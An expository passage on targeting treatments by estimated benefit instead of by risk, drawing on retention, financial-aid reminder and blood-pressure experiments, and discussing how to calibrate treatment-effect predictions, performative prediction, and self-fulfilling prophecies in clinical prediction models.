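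The company should rank people by the *treatment effect*, the difference that treatment makes to the outcome. Let Y(1) be a candidate's outcome with treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. The average effect for candidates with features X is

τ(X) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X].

If treatment costs c, in the same units as the outcome, the company should treat candidates for whom τ(X) is at least c. The proof is the same as for a threshold on an expected outcome, with Y(1) − Y(0) in place of Y. If a call costs 0.08 times the value of a renewal, the company should phone only second-year subscribers.

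In each row of the table, the effect is the number of people who renew only if called minus the number put off by a call. An experiment would measure this difference but not the two numbers behind it. An effect of five could mean ten people persuaded and five put off, or five persuaded and nobody put off. The company would make the same decision either way.

### When the two orderings agree

Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit give the same order if the benefit always rises with risk. This is true in the heart attack clinic, where the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk. The benefit is 0.25 × 0.46 for a patient at 46% risk and 0.25 × 0.22 for one at 22%. Similarly, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues assume in their diabetes example that the lifestyle programme prevents 58% of cases.

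If the share of events that a treatment prevents varies between patients, ranking them by risk can give a different order from ranking them by benefit. A drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks in patients at 40% risk and half of them in patients at 20% risk would prevent 4 heart attacks per 100 patients in the first group and 10 per 100 in the second.

Another common assumption is that treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose a reminder to file a form multiplies the odds of filing by 1.35. It would raise a 5% chance to 6.6%, a 45% chance to 52.5% and a 90% chance to 92.4%. The gain is largest for people in the middle, so a sensible rule would have two cutoffs. If a reminder is worth sending only when it adds at least five percentage points, the sender should choose people whose chance of filing without one is between 19% and 76%.

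Most of the medical risks in the earlier examples are well below 50%. In that range, patients at higher risk benefit more, whether the treatment reduces everyone's risk by the same percentage or everyone's odds by the same factor. This is a good reason to use thresholds on risk in preventive medicine. But someone has to check that the relative effect doesn't vary much with the features in the score.

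### Evidence from randomised experiments

Companies often try to keep customers by making offers to those most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) questioned this practice, using two experiments in which companies made offers to randomly chosen customers. A North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letter, and a Middle Eastern phone company texted customers an offer of extra credit (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*). Ascarza estimated how each customer's response to the offer depended on past behaviour. Choosing customers by their estimated response instead of their risk of leaving reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave.

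Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, explains that these comparisons are simulations using the experiments' data. Random assignment makes such simulations credible because, for any group a rule would choose, the data include similar customers with and without the offer.

Treatment can make some customers more likely to leave. *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) reports a large field experiment in which a company recommended cheaper plans to some of its customers. Over the next three months, 10% of the customers who got a recommendation left, compared with 6% of those who didn't. This would have been hard to predict without an experiment, because the offer was meant to save customers money. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* reports two more field experiments, in which ranking customers by the financial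 effect of an offer made campaigns more profitable than competing models did.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) contains the most detailed comparison. In trials in 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York texted and emailed randomly chosen community college students to remind them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. More than 53,000 students took part. The reminders raised the share who filed by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

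Athey and colleagues asked how much of the 2017 gain the university could have kept by reminding only half of the students. They estimated effects with a *causal forest*, which repeatedly splits students into groups by their features to make the effect differ as much as possible between groups. They also tried a simpler model, in which they predicted each student's chance of filing without a reminder and assumed that a reminder multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor.

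| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | 50% |
| Largest effect according to the causal forest | 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%) |
| Largest effect according to the simpler model | About 75% (67% to 84%) |

Targeting students unlikely to file was the worst of these rules, probably because many of them were too far from filing for a text message to make a difference. Students who had dropped out by the time of the reminders, for example, responded less than those still enrolled. The university might easily have chosen this rule, though, because students unlikely to file seem to need reminders most.

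Reminding the students most likely to file worked well, and for large numbers of reminders it did better than the causal forest. So a predicted outcome can be a good guide if someone knows whether to start with the highest or the lowest predictions, but here nobody knew that until the experiment was over. The most successful rule also used predicted outcomes, but it converted them into estimated effects before choosing students.

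The simpler model probably did better because effects are hard to estimate. In simulations based on the same students, the causal forest was best when effects varied a lot, and the simpler model was better when they varied little. In the latter case, halving the number of students made the causal forest do comparatively worse.

In medicine, *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) studied 10,672 people from two trials that had randomly assigned them a target for systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings) of either below 120 or below 140. According to *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025), giving the stricter target to people in that study with a pressure of 130 or more reduced their cardiovascular risk by an average of 1.65 percentage points. Giving it to people with a positive estimated benefit reduced theirs by 9.36 points.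 The results were similar when the researchers selected people by a cardiovascular risk score instead of blood pressure.

These are averages among the people each rule selects, so they don't show which rule would prevent more disease in total. The larger figure, a fall of 9.36 percentage points, is also surprising. In one of the two trials, the stricter target reduced cardiovascular risk by about 25%, and at that rate a fall this large would require an initial risk of 37%. The result therefore depends on some patients having a much larger relative benefit than others, and choosing patients by their estimated benefit tends to select those whose benefit was overestimated. A trial in new patients would be a better test.

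Other researchers prefer to select patients by risk. Physician's Weekly quotes a commentary by Diamond and colleagues, who would give intensive blood pressure treatment first to patients at the highest cardiovascular risk. They warn that doctors tend to treat patients less intensively when the risk of side effects is high.

In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, Inoue reports that insurance improved blood pressure mainly for people who had spent little or nothing on health care before. A programme that prioritised people with high expected costs would probably have put many of these low spenders last. For depression, however, the largest benefits went to older people with many existing health problems, so the right people to target depended on which benefit mattered.

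### What it means to calibrate a treatment effect

Let T be a model's prediction of the treatment effect. T is calibrated if

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T] = T,

so that among candidates with a predicted effect of five percentage points, treatment raises the outcome rate by five points on average. With a calibrated T, treating everyone for whom T is at least c is the best rule that uses only T. As with risk scores, a constant (here, the average effect of 6.4 points for every student) can be calibrated and still be no help in choosing.

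Checking a predicted effect is harder than checking a risk score. Each student either gets a reminder or doesn't, so we never observe Y(1) − Y(0) for anyone. In a randomised trial, we can compare the two groups at each value of T. Suppose 1,000 students have a predicted effect of ten percentage points. Of the 500 who get a reminder, 250 file, and of the 500 who don't, 220 file. The estimated effect is 50% − 44% = 6 percentage points, so the prediction looks too high.

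With so few students, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 12 points and includes the prediction. For a given margin of error, measuring an effect takes about four times as many people as measuring an outcome rate, because each half of the sample adds its own error. Effects are also usually much smaller than outcome rates, so a useful estimate of an effect needs a smaller margin of error.

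Another way to calculate the effect is to give each person a number that equals it on average. If half of the students get reminders, each student who files counts as +2 with a reminder and −2 without one, and everyone else counts as 0. The average in the example is (500 − 440)/1,000 = 0.06, the same six points. Ordinary calibration methods can then use these numbers in place of outcomes.

In 2023, van der Laan and colleagues developed causal isotonic calibration, a version of isotonic regression along these lines. Xu and Yadlowsky had defined an expected calibration error for treatment effects in 2022, with an estimator designed to keep random noise from being counted as miscalibration.

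Athey and colleagues measured calibration by a slope, which would be 1 for calibrated effects and 0 if the predicted differences between students were pure noise. Their slopes were between 0.55 and 0.79, so the causal forest exaggerated the differences. With a slope of 0.76 and an average effect of 6.4 points, a student with a predicted effect of 1 point would have a true effect of about 2.3 points. A university that thought a reminder was worth sending for a gain of two points would wrongly leave that student out. For the same reason, true effects may vary less than a reported range of predicted effects suggests. In *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, Knittel and Stolper (2025) reported that the predicted effects of messages encouraging households to save electricity ranged from roughly 1 to 33 kilowatt hours a month, around an average of 9.

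Estimating effects without a randomised trial requires stronger assumptions. The recorded features must include everything that influenced both whether a candidate was treated and the candidate's outcome. If doctors give a drug to patients who look unwell, and nobody records how they look, the drug will seem less effective than it is. The data must also include both treated and untreated candidates of every kind. The methods of Xu and Yadlowsky and of van der Laan and colleagues can use observational data, but both still have these requirements.

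A clinic that follows its threshold strictly will not have such data. If it treats everyone with a risk of 0.20 or more and nobody below that, it has no untreated patients with a risk of 0.46 to compare with the treated ones. This resembles selective labels, except that the clinic sees an outcome for every patient and lacks only the outcome under the other decision.

### When a working treatment makes the score look wrong

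The clinic's table gives each patient's risk without the drug. Once the clinic starts treating smokers, the drug prevents a quarter of their heart attacks. Their rate falls from 0.22 to 0.165 for those with normal blood pressure, and from 0.46 to 0.345 for those with high blood pressure. Anyone who compared scores with outcomes would conclude that the scores were a third too high for smokers, even though they were right about the risk without the drug.

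Suppose the clinic rebuilds its table from these outcomes. Smokers with normal blood pressure get a score of 0.165, which is below the threshold, so new patients like them don't get the drug. Their rate returns to 0.22, and the clinic loses 20 units of utility. When the clinic rebuilds the table again, they get a score of 0.22 and qualify for treatment, and the cycle repeats.

In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues coined the term *performative prediction* for settings like this, where using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. They proved that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in outcomes. A threshold violates that condition because a tiny change in a score can start or stop treatment.

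Outcomes can also change because better treatments become available, even if nobody acts on the score. IgA nephropathy is a kidney disease that often leads to kidney failure. An international tool published in 2019 estimates the risk that a patient with the disease will develop kidney failure or lose half their kidney function. Half the patients in the data used to build it had their diagnostic biopsy in 2006 or earlier, before several newer drugs came into use.

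Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN*, tested the tool on 677 patients at a Beijing hospital who had taken at least one of the newer drugs, and found that it overestimated their risk. For the version that uses information from the time of biopsy, the average gap between predicted and observed five-year risk was 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on whether it included race. The calibration slope was about 0.5, so the tool greatly exaggerated the differences between patients. In earlier tests on more than 1,000 patients each in China and Korea, the slope was 0.89 to 1.26. Shen and colleagues also found that the tool worked better for patients at their hospital who had not taken the new drugs.

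They conclude that the new drugs improve patients' outcomes. The patients had more severe disease at the start than those used to build the tool, which makes their low five-year risk more striking. But patient selection may explain part of the low risk. To be included, a patient needed at least 12 months of kidney measurements after starting a new drug, and half of the patients started more than 1.4 years after their biopsy. People whose kidneys failed early were less likely to be included, so the group would have had few early failures even if the drugs did nothing. Most of the bad outcomes came after the fifth year, which fits this explanation. Only 9.8% of patients reached the outcome within five years, but 28.1% did so by the end of the study.

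Shen and colleagues suggest updating the tool for patients on current treatments, which would give those patients a better idea of what to expect. But a doctor deciding whether to start a new drug needs to know the patient's risk without it, and the older scores may be closer to that risk. If doctors used scores refitted to treated patients, they might withhold a drug from someone whose predicted risk was low only because similar patients had taken it. The tool's developers did not intend it to guide treatment, but doctors might use an updated version that way.

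### When a harmful decision makes the score look right

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam and colleagues examine a worse possibility, where a model causes harm but its predictions still look accurate. In an example with invented numbers, a hospital gives an unpleasant cancer treatment to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones.

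| Tumour | Two-year survival with treatment | Two-year survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 30% | 10% |
| Slow-growing | 60% | 55% |

Every patient in the hospital's records received the treatment, so a model trained on those records gives perfectly calibrated survival scores of 0.30 and 0.60. The hospital then treats only patients who score at least 0.40, to spare the others a treatment that seems futile. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours, who scored 0.30 and benefited most from the treatment, falls to 10%, so 20 more of them die.

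The model now appears to rank patients better. Its AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.77, because more of the patients with low scores die. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was improving. If it checked calibration, it would find that only 10% of patients with a score of 0.30 survived. But if it then lowered their score to 0.10, the model would be perfectly calibrated again and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment. Its new records would also contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody could learn from those records that the treatment had worked.

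Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model is useless for decisions if it is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it. If 30% of patients with a score of 0.30 survive both before and after, using the model has not changed average survival at that score. The same is true at every other score, so total survival doesn't change either if the mix of patients stays the same.

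"Useless" is too strong if the hospital cares about anything besides the predicted outcome. Suppose a model identifies patients whom a drug doesn't help, and the hospital stops giving it to them. Their survival doesn't change, so the model remains calibrated, but they avoid the side effects. The result also doesn't apply when the action taken can't affect the outcome. Showing an ad doesn't change whether it is relevant to a search, and doing a biopsy doesn't change whether a patient already has cancer. In those cases, a model should stay calibrated after people start using it, as long as the mix of candidates stays the same.

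When treatment can change the outcome, the hospital needs to compare results with and without the model. In the cancer example, it could randomly assign half of the patients with each kind of tumour to the new policy and treat everyone in the other half. Under the new policy, the AUC would be higher but two-year survival would be lower, at 35% compared with 45% in the other half.
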